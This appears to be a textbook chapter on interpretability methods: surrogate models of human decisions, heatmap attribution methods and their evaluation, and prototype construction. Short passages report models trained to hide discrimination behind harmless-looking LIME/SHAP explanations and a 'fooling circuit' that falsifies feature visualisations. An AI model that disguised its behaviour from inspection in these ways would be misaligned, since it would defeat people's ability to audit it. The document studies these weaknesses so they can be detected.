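Since 2025, researchers have built neural surrogates of human decision-makers on a much larger scale. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, which was made by training Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model, to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The training data, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments with 60,092 participants and over ten million choices, with each participant's session written out as text. Centaur represents people in general, but it can adapt to one person from that person's earlier choices in the session.

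Centaur had an average negative log-likelihood of 0.44 on participants left out of the training, compared with 0.58 for Llama without this training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. So Centaur gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 64%, and the specialised models gave them 57%. Centaur predicted better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did better when magic carpets replaced spaceships in the cover story of an experiment, and when another experiment had three options instead of two.

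Predicting the next choice can be easy if people tend to repeat themselves. Binz and colleagues therefore also let Centaur play some tasks alone, feeding its own choices back to it. In a task with two options, Centaur earned about as much as people did (an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people) and explored the less familiar option to a similar extent.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was using statistical shortcuts. They tested it on the four tasks where it had fitted people best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when they removed the instructions, and even when the instructions told it always to answer "J". When they left only the sequence of choices, it beat the specialised models on two of the four. They conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions.

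The test with "J" is weaker than it looks, because the participants never received that instruction and their earlier choices in the transcript showed that they were not following it. A good predictor of those participants should therefore ignore it. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it used some of the removed information. The result for bare choices is harder to dismiss, since it shows that on some tasks a model can beat the specialised models without any information about the person's options.

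In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on the same data and removed information more selectively. They kept the layout of the text and the person's choices, but replaced the details of the options and outcomes with generic words. This destroyed 75.7% of what the models had learned from training and made their predictions worse than chance. The models therefore depended on the content of the experiments as well as on earlier choices. But losing information should only reduce a model's predictions to chance level, so the unfamiliar wording may have caused part of the damage.

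Oh and Gobet also found surrogates that score similarly on familiar data but differ elsewhere. Eight of their models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on Psych-101. On 18 new experiments from its successor, Psych-201, the same eight scored between 0.788 and 1.033. All 14 of their models beat the best untrained language model on Psych-101, but only three did so on the new experiments. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) describes Psych-201 as containing data from 208,021 participants.

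Oh and Gobet recommend such models for estimating how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. They do not regard the models as theories of how people choose. Other critics go further. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, see Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur lacks basic constraints of the human mind, and that even a perfect imitation would leave psychologists without an explanation.

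Binz and colleagues' case study shows how an unreadable surrogate can help to find a readable one. People had chosen between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts of differing reliability. A language model produced a rule in which people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The researchers looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and found that people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies reduced the misfit to 71.7.

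The new model is as accurate as Centaur and much easier to understand. However, the researchers seem to have used the same participants' choices both to find the change and to measure the improvement, so new participants would provide a fairer test. Binz and colleagues take the result as evidence that people combine two shortcuts rather than weighing up all the ratings. But both shortcuts can be written as weighted sums of the ratings, and the average of two weighted sums is another weighted sum. If the researchers combined the shortcuts by averaging, the winning model also describes a person who weighs up all the ratings, with different weights from those in the original study.

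### Tiny networks for individual subjects

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, took the opposite approach and fitted a very small recurrent network to each subject. The subjects were monkeys, rats, mice and people who repeatedly chose between options whose rewards changed over time. A recurrent network keeps a few numbers in memory and updates them after every trial. For the animals, networks with one to four units predicted choices better than more than 30 established models, though sometimes only slightly. The networks that best fitted people's choices had 5 to 20 units.

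These networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to beat the established models, but the human experiments had only 150 to 200 trials per person. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on all subjects, then trained a tiny network for each individual to match the large network's probabilities. For one mouse, this reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. However, the individual's network may also reproduce habits that are common in the group but absent in that individual.

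With so few units, the analyst can plot how each outcome changes the network's preferences. In a two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices, the value of an unrewarded option moved towards the value of the other option, whereas standard models assume it moves towards zero. Ji-An and colleagues added this effect to a standard model, which predicted choices better than the version with ordinary forgetting and almost as well as the network. This comparison is better evidence for the effect than the network's accuracy alone because it tests the effect against an alternative, though a third mechanism might produce the same choices.

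They also fitted networks to simulated subjects whose strategies they knew. The networks predicted these subjects as well as the true strategies did, and the best network had as many units as the simulated subject had internal variables. The surrogate therefore matched the interpreter in at least one property besides its predictions. However, the simulated subjects used textbook strategies, and those of real subjects may be harder to recover.

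### Testing rival surrogates where they disagree

New cases are most informative when well-fitting surrogates make different predictions about them. In the smoke example, about four of 200 held-out images would show smoke or an explosion but not both. If the user also reverses 10% of judgements at random, the surrogate that detects explosions has an expected fidelity of 90% and the one that detects smoke 88%, which are too close to tell apart with 200 images. With 20 new images that each show only one of the two features, the explosion surrogate should match the user's judgement about 18 times and the smoke surrogate about twice.

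To find such cases, the analyst fits several surrogates of different classes, or of the same class with different seeds and features, and keeps those with similar fidelity. The analyst then runs them on a large pool of unjudged inputs and asks the interpreter to judge the ones on which the surrogates disagree. In the running example, asking about either 000 or 001 rules out two of the four functions that fit, whatever the user answers.

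If the interpreter contradicts every surrogate, the features probably leave out something it relies on. Surrogates that all agree may still share a mistake, especially if they use the same features. For example, if nobody has recorded explosions, every surrogate may rely on smoke instead. Cases chosen because the surrogates disagree on them are unusual, so the analyst should leave them out of the estimate of overall fidelity. The analyst should also choose realistic cases where possible.

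With table access, the analyst can look for disagreements only among the existing cases, but can still make two other checks. The analyst can measure fidelity separately for different kinds of input, because a surrogate that agrees with an annotator on 95% of all posts might agree on only 60% of those in a particular dialect. The analyst can also add a feature that the interpreter could not have seen, such as the time of posting for an annotator who read only the text. If adding the time improves the surrogate's predictions, it must be a proxy for something in the text, and the surrogate's other features may be proxies too.

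## Heatmaps: which parts of an input drove one judgement

A surrogate describes how an interpreter judges in general, but often we want to explain a single judgement, such as why a classifier labelled a photograph "dog". A heatmap colours each part of the input by its attribution, a number for how much that part contributed to the judgement. The parts can be pixels, larger patches, words or named features such as humour. A heatmap usually explains the score a model computes for one class, so the same photograph has one heatmap for "dog" and another for "cat".

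In *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, Alber (2019) divides the methods into two groups by the access they need. Some run the model repeatedly on altered inputs and use only its outputs or gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each input number). Others send a quantity backwards through the network by special rules, which requires access to the network's internals but is usually faster. In Alber's examples, Integrated Gradients took 32 runs of the model, LIME took 1,000, and covering up a photograph patch by patch took 3,136.

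For human interpreters, analysts usually compute the heatmap from a surrogate, as in LIME. The heatmap then inherits the surrogate's mistakes, such as detecting smoke instead of explosions, and the instability that Caraker and colleagues found when refitting models with correlated features. With only three yes/no features, though, a person can judge all eight combinations, and those judgements are enough to calculate the Shapley values described below without a surrogate.

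### What would change the score and what made it up

Suppose an LLM grades answers by the formula grade = 0.02 × words + 3 × correct. A correct answer of 300 words gets 9 points, 6 for its length and 3 for being correct. But cutting ten words would lower the grade by only 0.2 points, while making the answer wrong would lower it by 3. Heatmap methods differ in whether they measure how much each part of the input contributed to the grade or how much the grade would change if that part changed.

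A gradient heatmap shows how strongly the score would respond to a small change in each input number. The software runs the input forwards through the model once, then works backwards once to find ∂f/∂xᵢ for every input number xᵢ, and displays these values or their absolute values. Because the gradient describes only tiny changes, it can understate an input's contribution when the score levels off. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the score rises from 0 to 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034. If x were the amount of fur in a photograph, the fur would account for nearly the whole score, yet a gradient heatmap would leave it almost blank.

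Integrated Gradients measures what made up the score, compared with a baseline x′ such as a black image:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, the software does this in four steps.

1. Create a series of inputs that change gradually from the baseline to the actual input, typically 20 to 300 of them.
2. Calculate the gradient at each one.
3. Average the gradients for each input number.
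4. Multiply each average by the distance that input number has moved from its baseline value.

For the fur, this gives 0.993, because the average includes the early part of the route, where the score rises steeply. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This holds because each small change in the score along the route is the sum of every feature's gradient times its movement.

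### Relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score at the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the input. A unit with activation xᵢ contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to unit j in the next layer, where wᵢⱼ is the weight of their connection. Under the basic rule, it receives the same share of that unit's relevance R:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

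If two units contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the attributions add up to the score.

The basic rule fails when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 3 and −2.9, the two units receive 240 and −232. One alternative rule adds a small constant to the denominator, and another ignores negative weights. Analysts often use different rules in different layers, so two LRP heatmaps of the same judgement may differ. Under some rules, an input that the model ignores can still receive relevance. Some methods that look different also give the same result. For example, in a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants added at each unit), LRP with the small constant is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient.

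Grad-CAM is a method for convolutional networks, which detect patterns in images. Each layer of such a network produces feature maps Aᵏ, grids of numbers that record where the layer found a particular pattern. Grad-CAM usually takes the last convolutional layer and calculates

αₖ = average of ∂f/∂Aᵏ over all positions

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Grad-CAM gives a pattern a large weight if more of it would raise the score, and the heatmap shows where the heavily weighted patterns occur. ReLU removes negative values, so the heatmap does not show evidence against the class. The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the image. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the grid often has only 7 × 7 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels, so the heatmap looks like soft blobs. The heatmap's values do not add up to the score.

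### Shapley values for one disliked image

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 solution to the problem of dividing a group's earnings among its members. For heatmaps, the members are features and the earnings are the score. We start from the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and record how much each switch changes the score. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. If v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present, and d is the number of features, this average is

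φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

Under the example rule, the user dislikes image 5 (111), which has nudity, humour and explosions. Our baseline is 000, an image with none of these features, which the user likes. The score goes from 1 to 0 from the baseline to image 5, so we have a change of −1 to divide among the three features.

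| Order of adding the features | Score at each stage | Nudity | Humour | Explosions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nudity, humour, explosions | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| nudity, explosions, humour | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| humour, nudity, explosions | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| humour, explosions, nudity | 1, 0, 1, 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| explosions, nudity, humour | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| explosions, humour, nudity | 1, 1, 1, 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
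| **Average** | | **−1/3** | **−5/6** | **+1/6** |

Humour looks like the main reason for the dislike. Integrated Gradients gives the same three numbers if we apply it to the formula for the example rule, 1 − H + H × E − H × E × N, and let the features take values between 0 and 1. The gradient of that formula at 111 is −1 for nudity, −1 for humour and 0 for explosions. This matches the effect of removing one feature at a time, since removing either the nudity or the humour alone would make the user like the image, while removing the explosions would change nothing. For someone editing the image, nudity and humour are therefore equally important.

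If we instead use image 0 (010), which has only humour, as the baseline, there is a change of 0 to divide, because the user dislikes that image too. Humour is the same in both images, so it gets 0. If we add nudity first, neither step changes the score. If we add explosions first, the score rises to 1, then falls back to 0 when we add nudity. The Shapley values are therefore −1/2 for nudity, 0 for humour and +1/2 for explosions. Changing the baseline has taken humour from the main reason to no reason, although the image, the user and the method are the same. Both results are correct. The first explains why image 5 gets a different judgement from an empty image, and the second explains why it gets the same judgement as an image with only humour.

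With the baseline 000, the calculation also uses judgements that nobody collected, because the user never saw 000 or 001. If the user would have disliked 000 and liked 001, which fits the six known judgements equally well, the values would be 0 for nudity, −1/2 for humour and +1/2 for explosions. An analyst with table access would have to fill these gaps with a surrogate model's predictions.

Three features require eight judgements, and each additional feature doubles that number. SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values, therefore includes faster ways to obtain them. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of feature combinations. Like LIME, it fits a weighted regression, but its weights are chosen to give Shapley values. TreeSHAP calculates the exact values quickly for models built from decision trees.

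### The five choices behind a heatmap

Sarpong and Commey trace most differences between heatmap methods to five choices, which users rarely see.

| Choice | What it settles | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| value function | what it means for a feature to be absent | Shapley values |
| baseline | what the input is compared with | Integrated Gradients and most others |
| path | the route from the baseline to the input | Integrated Gradients |
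| perturbation distribution | which altered inputs to try | LIME, covering up patches |
| conservation rule | how relevance passes from layer to layer | LRP |

The choice of value function matters most when features are correlated. Suppose that half of all images show both smoke and explosions, the other half show neither, and a user likes exactly the images with explosions. To explain why the user likes an image with both, we can replace an absent feature with its value in a randomly chosen image. Explosions then get the whole difference from the average score, +0.5, and smoke gets 0. Alternatively, we can infer the absent feature from those present. Since smoke implies explosions, each gets +0.25. The first result shows what the user's judgement depends on, while the second also includes features that are only correlated with it. However, the first method requires a score for smoke without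 explosions, which never occurs in the data. Researchers disagree about which method should be the default, so a Shapley value is hard to interpret unless the analyst names the value function.

A baseline can also hide features the model uses. Integrated Gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, even if the model recognises a black cat by its colour. For tabular data, the usual baseline is a row of zeros, which may not describe any realistic case. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) showed on such data that the choice of baseline can significantly change how well attributions separate important features from unimportant ones.

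Even with a fixed baseline, the path determines how the total is divided between the features. Take f = x₁ × x₂, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). Along a straight line, each feature gets 1/2. If x₁ changes first, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1, because the product stays at zero until x₂ changes. Each row of the table for image 5 is a path that changes one feature at a time, and the Shapley value averages over these paths.

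Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two heatmaps is evidence about the model only if the two share these choices. This rule is useful, but the right choices still depend on what the heatmap is for.

### What an exact attribution can leave open

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that even perfectly calculated attributions can be no better than guessing as evidence of how a model behaves near an input. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's, or the average score if there are several baselines. Linearity concerns models that are sums of separate functions, one for each feature:

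f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

In such a model, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. By completeness, this must be fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ). The attribution therefore depends only on the function's values at the input and the baseline, not on its values between them.

Suppose a photograph has a brightness of 1 and the baseline has a brightness of 0. In model A, the score rises steadily with brightness, from 0 to 1. In model B, it rises from 0 to 2 at half brightness, then falls to 1. Brightness gets an attribution of 1 in both models, so you can't tell from the attribution whether making the photograph slightly darker would lower the score, as in model A, or raise it, as in model B.

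The general proof uses the same idea. For any behaviour near the input, one can construct a model with that behaviour and adjust it elsewhere until the attributions reach any desired values. Suppose an analyst has a test that uses the attributions to decide whether a model has some local property, such as a score that rises with brightness. Let sensitivity be the lowest rate at which the test detects the property in any model that has it, and specificity the lowest rate at which it correctly rules the property out in any model that lacks it. The theorem states that

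sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss also gives a sum of 1. The result applies to common uses of heatmaps, such as finding features that a model should not rely on or telling rejected applicants what to change.

The theorem makes two main assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain pairs like A and B. Neural networks easily satisfy this, but weighted sums do not, because the slope of a weighted sum is the same everywhere and can be worked out from the attribution. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the analyst is asking about. Because the sensitivity and specificity are worst cases, the theorem does not show that attributions mislead for typical trained networks, but it does show that an analyst who relies on them needs some other reason to believe the network is well behaved between the baseline and the input.

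The gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. The gradient easily distinguishes the two models, with a slope of 1 in model A and −2 in model B, although it may be wrong about larger changes. The theorem also does not cover Matryoshka attribution, a newer method for language models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) shows that the method only compares scores with one another, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing and their sum is arbitrary. But a method's exemption from the theorem is not evidence that its attributions are informative, since the theorem does not cover random numbers either.

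Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then querying the model directly. They found that repeated queries can outperform more complicated attribution methods. For example, to find out whether darkening a photograph by up to 10% would lower its "dog" score, we can make copies darkened by random amounts within that range and count how often the score falls. With 400 copies, the standard error of this share is at most 2.5 percentage points. However, the analyst has to know what to ask, while a heatmap can draw attention to something unexpected.

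Defenders of attribution can reply that it is a correct answer to a narrower question. Changing the brightness from the baseline's to the photograph's does add exactly 1 to the score in both models, and Integrated Gradients is not meant to predict what happens if we darken the picture. Sarpong and Commey likewise regard dependence on the baseline as correct, provided the researcher states which baseline was used. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) makes a similar distinction between SHAP, which divides a model's output among the features, and counterfactual explanations, which identify changes that lead to a different prediction.

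The reply is right about the mathematics, but people often use heatmaps to answer the broader question. Sarpong and Commey themselves list misreadings from published work, such as the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. The Shapley values for image 5 show how wrong this reading can be. Explosions have an attribution of +1/6, yet removing them makes no difference. Nudity's attribution is less than half of humour's, although removing either one alone would change the judgement.

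The theorem limits what anyone can infer from a single method's attributions. Sarpong and Commey also cite it to explain why different methods disagree, which is a misunderstanding. For a sum of separate functions, all complete and linear methods with the same baseline agree exactly, and *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the standard axioms tend to produce similar attributions more generally. Agreement between two such methods is therefore weak evidence that either reveals what the analyst wants to know.

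### Early tests: random weights and disagreement

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and drawing the heatmap again. If the heatmap looks the same, it cannot be showing what the network learned. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back, failed this test. Its heatmaps showed convincing, sharp outlines of the object, but they hardly changed when the weights were random. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients passed, and the results for the Grad-CAM family were mixed. Guided backpropagation also failed a second test, in which the researchers trained a network on shuffled labels. Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement, because a heatmap can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong things.

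Krishna and colleagues later compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that both methods explain the same score and use the same features, baseline and value function, and then measuring the approximation error of each. Only disagreement that remains after these checks counts against the methods.

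Heatmaps can be manipulated. Researchers have shown that tiny changes to an image can drastically alter its heatmap while leaving the prediction almost the same. Slack and colleagues trained models that discriminated on real cases but had harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations. The models behaved differently on the unnatural inputs that these methods create by deleting features. A heatmap from someone with an interest in the result therefore needs independent checking.

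### Do heatmaps beat a random map?

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, tested whether a heatmap could serve as evidence that a photograph in an online product review is AI-generated. They blurred the regions of each photograph in the order the heatmap ranked them, measured the average fall in the detector's score, and repeated this with a random map. A heatmap passed only if the 95% confidence interval for its advantage over the random map lay entirely above zero. They also tested two maps that do not depend on the detector, a blob in the centre of the image and a map of the image's edges.

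Of the 15 genuine methods, 12 passed on 200 real photographs in which AI had edited one area, and eight passed on 60 fully generated images. The best methods in both cases worked by hiding parts of the image, and Integrated Gradients also passed both times. The three that failed on the edited photographs were all relatives of Grad-CAM. One of them had an advantage of 0.006 on the edited photographs, compared with 0.176 for covering up patches, and was significantly worse than random on the generated images. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, but this detector used a transformer, so the failure may not apply to convolutional networks.

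The results depended on the detector as well as the method. Kuturin and colleagues had first tested an earlier detector that classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. No heatmap did better than random on it, probably because its score hardly changed from image to image. The results also depended on how regions were deleted. On the earlier detector, filling them with an average colour instead of blurring them reversed the sign of the advantage for a whole family of heatmaps. Kuturin and colleagues tested the improved detector only with blurring, so the ranking of methods on it might also change with another kind of deletion.

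A heatmap's overlap with the edited area was a poor guide to whether it passed. A random map scored 0.170 on overlap and the best reliable heatmap scored 0.466, but the blob in the centre scored 0.462 without using the detector. Covering up patches scored only 0.256, although it was among the best at lowering the detector's score. One reason is that people tend to edit objects near the middle of a photograph. Another is that the editing tools also changed pixels outside the target area, so the detector could have found evidence there.

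### Scores that reward the wrong heatmap

Developers often compare heatmap methods by a single quality score, and some scores are easy to game. Average Drop measures how much a model's confidence falls when only the highlighted parts of an image remain visible. A map that highlights everything gets a perfect result, because nothing is hidden. The composite score ADCC was meant to prevent this by also rewarding maps that highlight little and stay similar when the method is reapplied to the masked image.

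Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, found a way around this too. They built a map with the value 0.5 at every pixel except two, which were set to 0 and 1. On 1,000 photographs and four networks, this useless map scored about as well as real methods on both Average Drop and ADCC. Another score, ROAD, correctly rated it as poor. ROAD removes pixels in order of importance, once starting with the most important and once with the least, and compares the model's confidence in the two cases.

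To find out which scores to trust, the researchers needed images with a known correct heatmap. They placed small geometric shapes on crowded picture-book scenes and trained networks to name the shape. Every shape appeared on the same mix of backgrounds, so the networks couldn't use the background to identify it, yet they reached about 99% accuracy. The correct heatmap should therefore cover the shape. Of the scores tested, Average Drop had the lowest correlation with the true quality of heatmaps, and ARCC had the highest. ARCC is the researchers' own score, which replaces Average Drop with ROAD in the composite. On a second dataset, made by another team, ARCC and ROAD did equally well.

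This design rules out reliance on the background, but it doesn't prove that a network uses the whole shape. A network might recognise a triangle by one corner, and a heatmap of only that corner would be correct but score lower. The best method also varied with the network. Measured by ARCC, DeepLIFT ranked first of the ten standard methods on one network and last on another, so a ranking from one model is a poor basis for choosing a method for another.

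Many studies instead compare heatmaps with an area that experts have marked, such as a tumour. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, examined how much the results depend on the details of this comparison. They applied four methods to two sets of artificial shapes, brain scans and lung scans. For each image they derived four references from the same marked area: the full region, its boundary, a box around it and a single point. They also computed each score twice, from the full range of attributions ("soft") and from only those above a threshold ("hard").

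They then ranked how well the heatmaps matched the different references. They measured the agreement between soft and hard scores with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. It was 0.67 for the flat artificial shapes, 0.42 for the solid shapes and the brain scans, and −0.17 for the lung scans. The best-matching reference changed for one of the four methods on the flat shapes and brain scans, two on the solid shapes and three on the lung scans. Scores based on distance were especially sensitive to the threshold, while those based only on whether the highest attribution falls inside the marked area were stable.

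With only four methods, the exact percentages mean little, but the reversal on the lung scans is a warning for medical studies that report a single score. As Karagoz and colleagues acknowledge, even a stable score measures how well the heatmap agrees with the expert, not how well it reflects what the model used. Domeniconi and colleagues describe X-rays in which every tumour image happens to have a small cross at the bottom. A model may learn to rely on the cross, and a heatmap that correctly highlights it would seem wrong to a doctor and score badly against the marked tumour. A better test is to plant such a clue deliberately, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the heatmap highlights it.

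### What to report beside a heatmap

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items to report with any attribution. The right-hand column applies them to the Shapley values for image 5.

| What to state | For image 5 (111) |
|---|---|
| the model and the score explained | the example rule, with like = 1 and dislike = 0 |
| the features and how they are displayed | nudity, humour and explosions, with signs and no rescaling |
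| the baseline | 000 |
| what absence means | the feature takes its baseline value |
| the path or sampling method | all six orders of adding the features |
| which axioms hold | complete and linear, so the impossibility theorem is relevant |
| approximation error and randomness | none |
| a check that the result depends on the model | if the user disliked 000, the values would be 0, −1/2 and +1/2 |
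| tests of accuracy and stability | removing humour reverses the judgement, but so does removing nudity |
| known weaknesses | two of the eight judgements are assumed, and the baseline 010 reduces humour to 0 |

For images, the experiments on AI-image detection suggest also comparing the heatmap with a random map and a centred blob, using more than one way of deleting regions. The colours need explaining too, because hiding small or negative attributions can make a scattered heatmap look focused.

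If the heatmap describes a surrogate for a person, the analyst should also report the surrogate's fidelity and whether it gave the same judgement as the person on that input. Otherwise the heatmap may explain a judgement that the person never made.

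## Prototypes: what the interpreter counts as typical

To find a prototype, the analyst starts from a judgement, such as "dog", and looks for an input that the interpreter counts as typical of it, whereas a heatmap is used to explain the interpreter's judgement of a given input. One picture can show a combination of features that would take a paragraph to describe. But some methods return the most extreme input instead of the most typical one. For example, an LLM grader that adds 0.02 points per word would give its highest grade to an endless answer, which is not a typical good answer.

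### Constructing an input with the highest score

Activation maximisation, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, searches for the input x* that gives the highest score f(x). The score can belong to a class or to a single unit inside a network. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the goal and the repeated step as

x* = argmax f(x)

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

For an image classifier, the software typically starts from random pixels and calculates how the score would change with each pixel (the gradient). It then changes each pixel's value slightly in the direction that raises the score. The analyst chooses the step size η and the number of steps. The search may stop at a local maximum, so different starting points can produce different images. Calculating the gradient requires access to the classifier's internals, or a surrogate that has gradients.

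We can apply this to the regression surrogate for the six images, like = 1.33 − 0.5 × nudity − 1.0 × humour + 0.33 × explosions. Its gradient is the same everywhere. We start each feature at 0.5, use a step size of 0.5, and keep the features between 0 and 1.

| Step | Nudity | Humour | Explosions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.61 |
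| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.67 |

The prototype is 001, an image with explosions only, which nobody judged. Of the four functions that fit the six judgements, two predict that the user would like it and two predict that the user wouldn't. So the image the surrogate rates highest may be one the user dislikes. An analyst with query access should show it to the user before drawing conclusions.

Without the limits of 0 and 1, the search would keep adding explosions forever. A similar problem occurs with neural networks, because a small colour image has about 150,000 pixel values and many combinations of tiny changes raise the score without producing anything recognisable. Analysts therefore subtract a penalty for unnaturalness, R(x), and maximise f(x) − λR(x). The penalty might grow with the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckled images.

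The penalty can determine the result. If we subtract a fixed amount greater than 0.5 from the score of any combination that never occurs among the six images, the winner changes from 001 to image 1 (101), which scores 1.17. Some researchers use a generative model to keep the images realistic, but Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) point out in *VITAL* that it is then unclear which parts of the image come from the network under study and which from the generator.

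Even with penalties, images constructed for newer networks tend to repeat the same pattern many times. If one dog's eye raises the score, twenty eyes may raise it further. VITAL imitates real images instead of maximising the score. It takes photographs from the class, or image patches that strongly activate the unit, and records the distribution of activations they cause in several layers. It then adjusts the new image until its activations have a similar distribution. Since real photographs contain few eyes, the new image should also contain few.

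Imitating the statistics of photographs that activate a unit could also copy irrelevant scenery, because a unit that detects animals' ears often fires on photographs with grass in them. Görgün and colleagues' method, VITAL, therefore weights the activations by layer-wise relevance propagation, so that it uses only patterns that contribute to the unit's response. In their tests, which included a study with 58 people, VITAL's images were easier to understand than those of earlier construction methods, although all the methods handled complex spatial arrangements poorly. These comparisons do not show whether the images are more useful than the photographs whose statistics they imitate.

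### Do constructed images help people predict a unit?

An earlier experiment found that real photographs helped people predict what would activate part of a network better than constructed images did. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed ten people images that activated part of a network very strongly or very weakly, then asked them which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time after seeing constructed images and 92% after seeing real photographs, where guessing would give 50%. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 65% of the time after seeing a single constructed image and 73% after seeing a single photograph. Experts did no better than lay people.

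The constructed images were therefore informative, but less so than examples that take almost no effort to find. Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as possible by using new photographs with extreme activations, so people would probably do worse on ordinary ones. They also tested only one construction method on one old network, Inception V1.

Constructed images can also be manipulated. For *Don't trust your eyes*, a 2023 study of the reliability of feature visualisations, researchers added a "fooling circuit" to a network. The network classified photographs as accurately as before, but activation maximisation now produced whatever picture they had chosen, such as the Mona Lisa. This requires access to the model, so it mainly matters when the model's owner supplies the pictures as evidence. The study also found that, even in networks that have not been tampered with, constructed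 images mostly take different paths through the network from natural images. A picture can therefore activate a unit strongly without showing how natural images activate it.

The best check is to give the constructed input to the interpreter, which is possible even if the interpreter is a human brain. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) trained a surrogate to predict brain scans from a neural network's activations, constructed images that maximised the predicted response of particular visual regions, and showed some of them to people in a scanner. The images reliably produced strong responses in the targeted regions. This confirms the surrogate's predictions on unusual inputs, where surrogates are least trustworthy. However, an image that excites a region need not resemble what the region usually responds to.

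### Selecting real cases and criticisms

The simplest way to select a prototype is to take the real case with the highest score. Among the six images, the regression surrogate scores image 1 highest. Using a real case avoids impossible inputs, but the case selected may still be extreme.

Another approach is to look for cases that represent the whole group. MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo introduced in 2016, chooses prototypes that minimise the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

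MMD² = (average similarity within the data) + (average similarity within the prototypes) − 2 × (average similarity between data and prototypes)

Good prototypes resemble many cases but not each other. The method then adds criticisms, which are cases the prototypes represent badly. It finds them by comparing each case's average similarity to the data with its average similarity to the prototypes.

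To find one prototype for the user's three likes, we can give two identical images a similarity of 1 and halve that value for every digit that differs.

| Liked image | Average similarity to the three likes | Similarity to image 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (101) | 0.58 | 1 | (prototype) |
| 2 (011) | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 4 (100) | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

Image 1 is the prototype because it has the highest average similarity, and image 2 is the criticism. We might conclude from image 1 alone that the user likes nudity. Image 2 contains no nudity and shows that the user sometimes likes humour.

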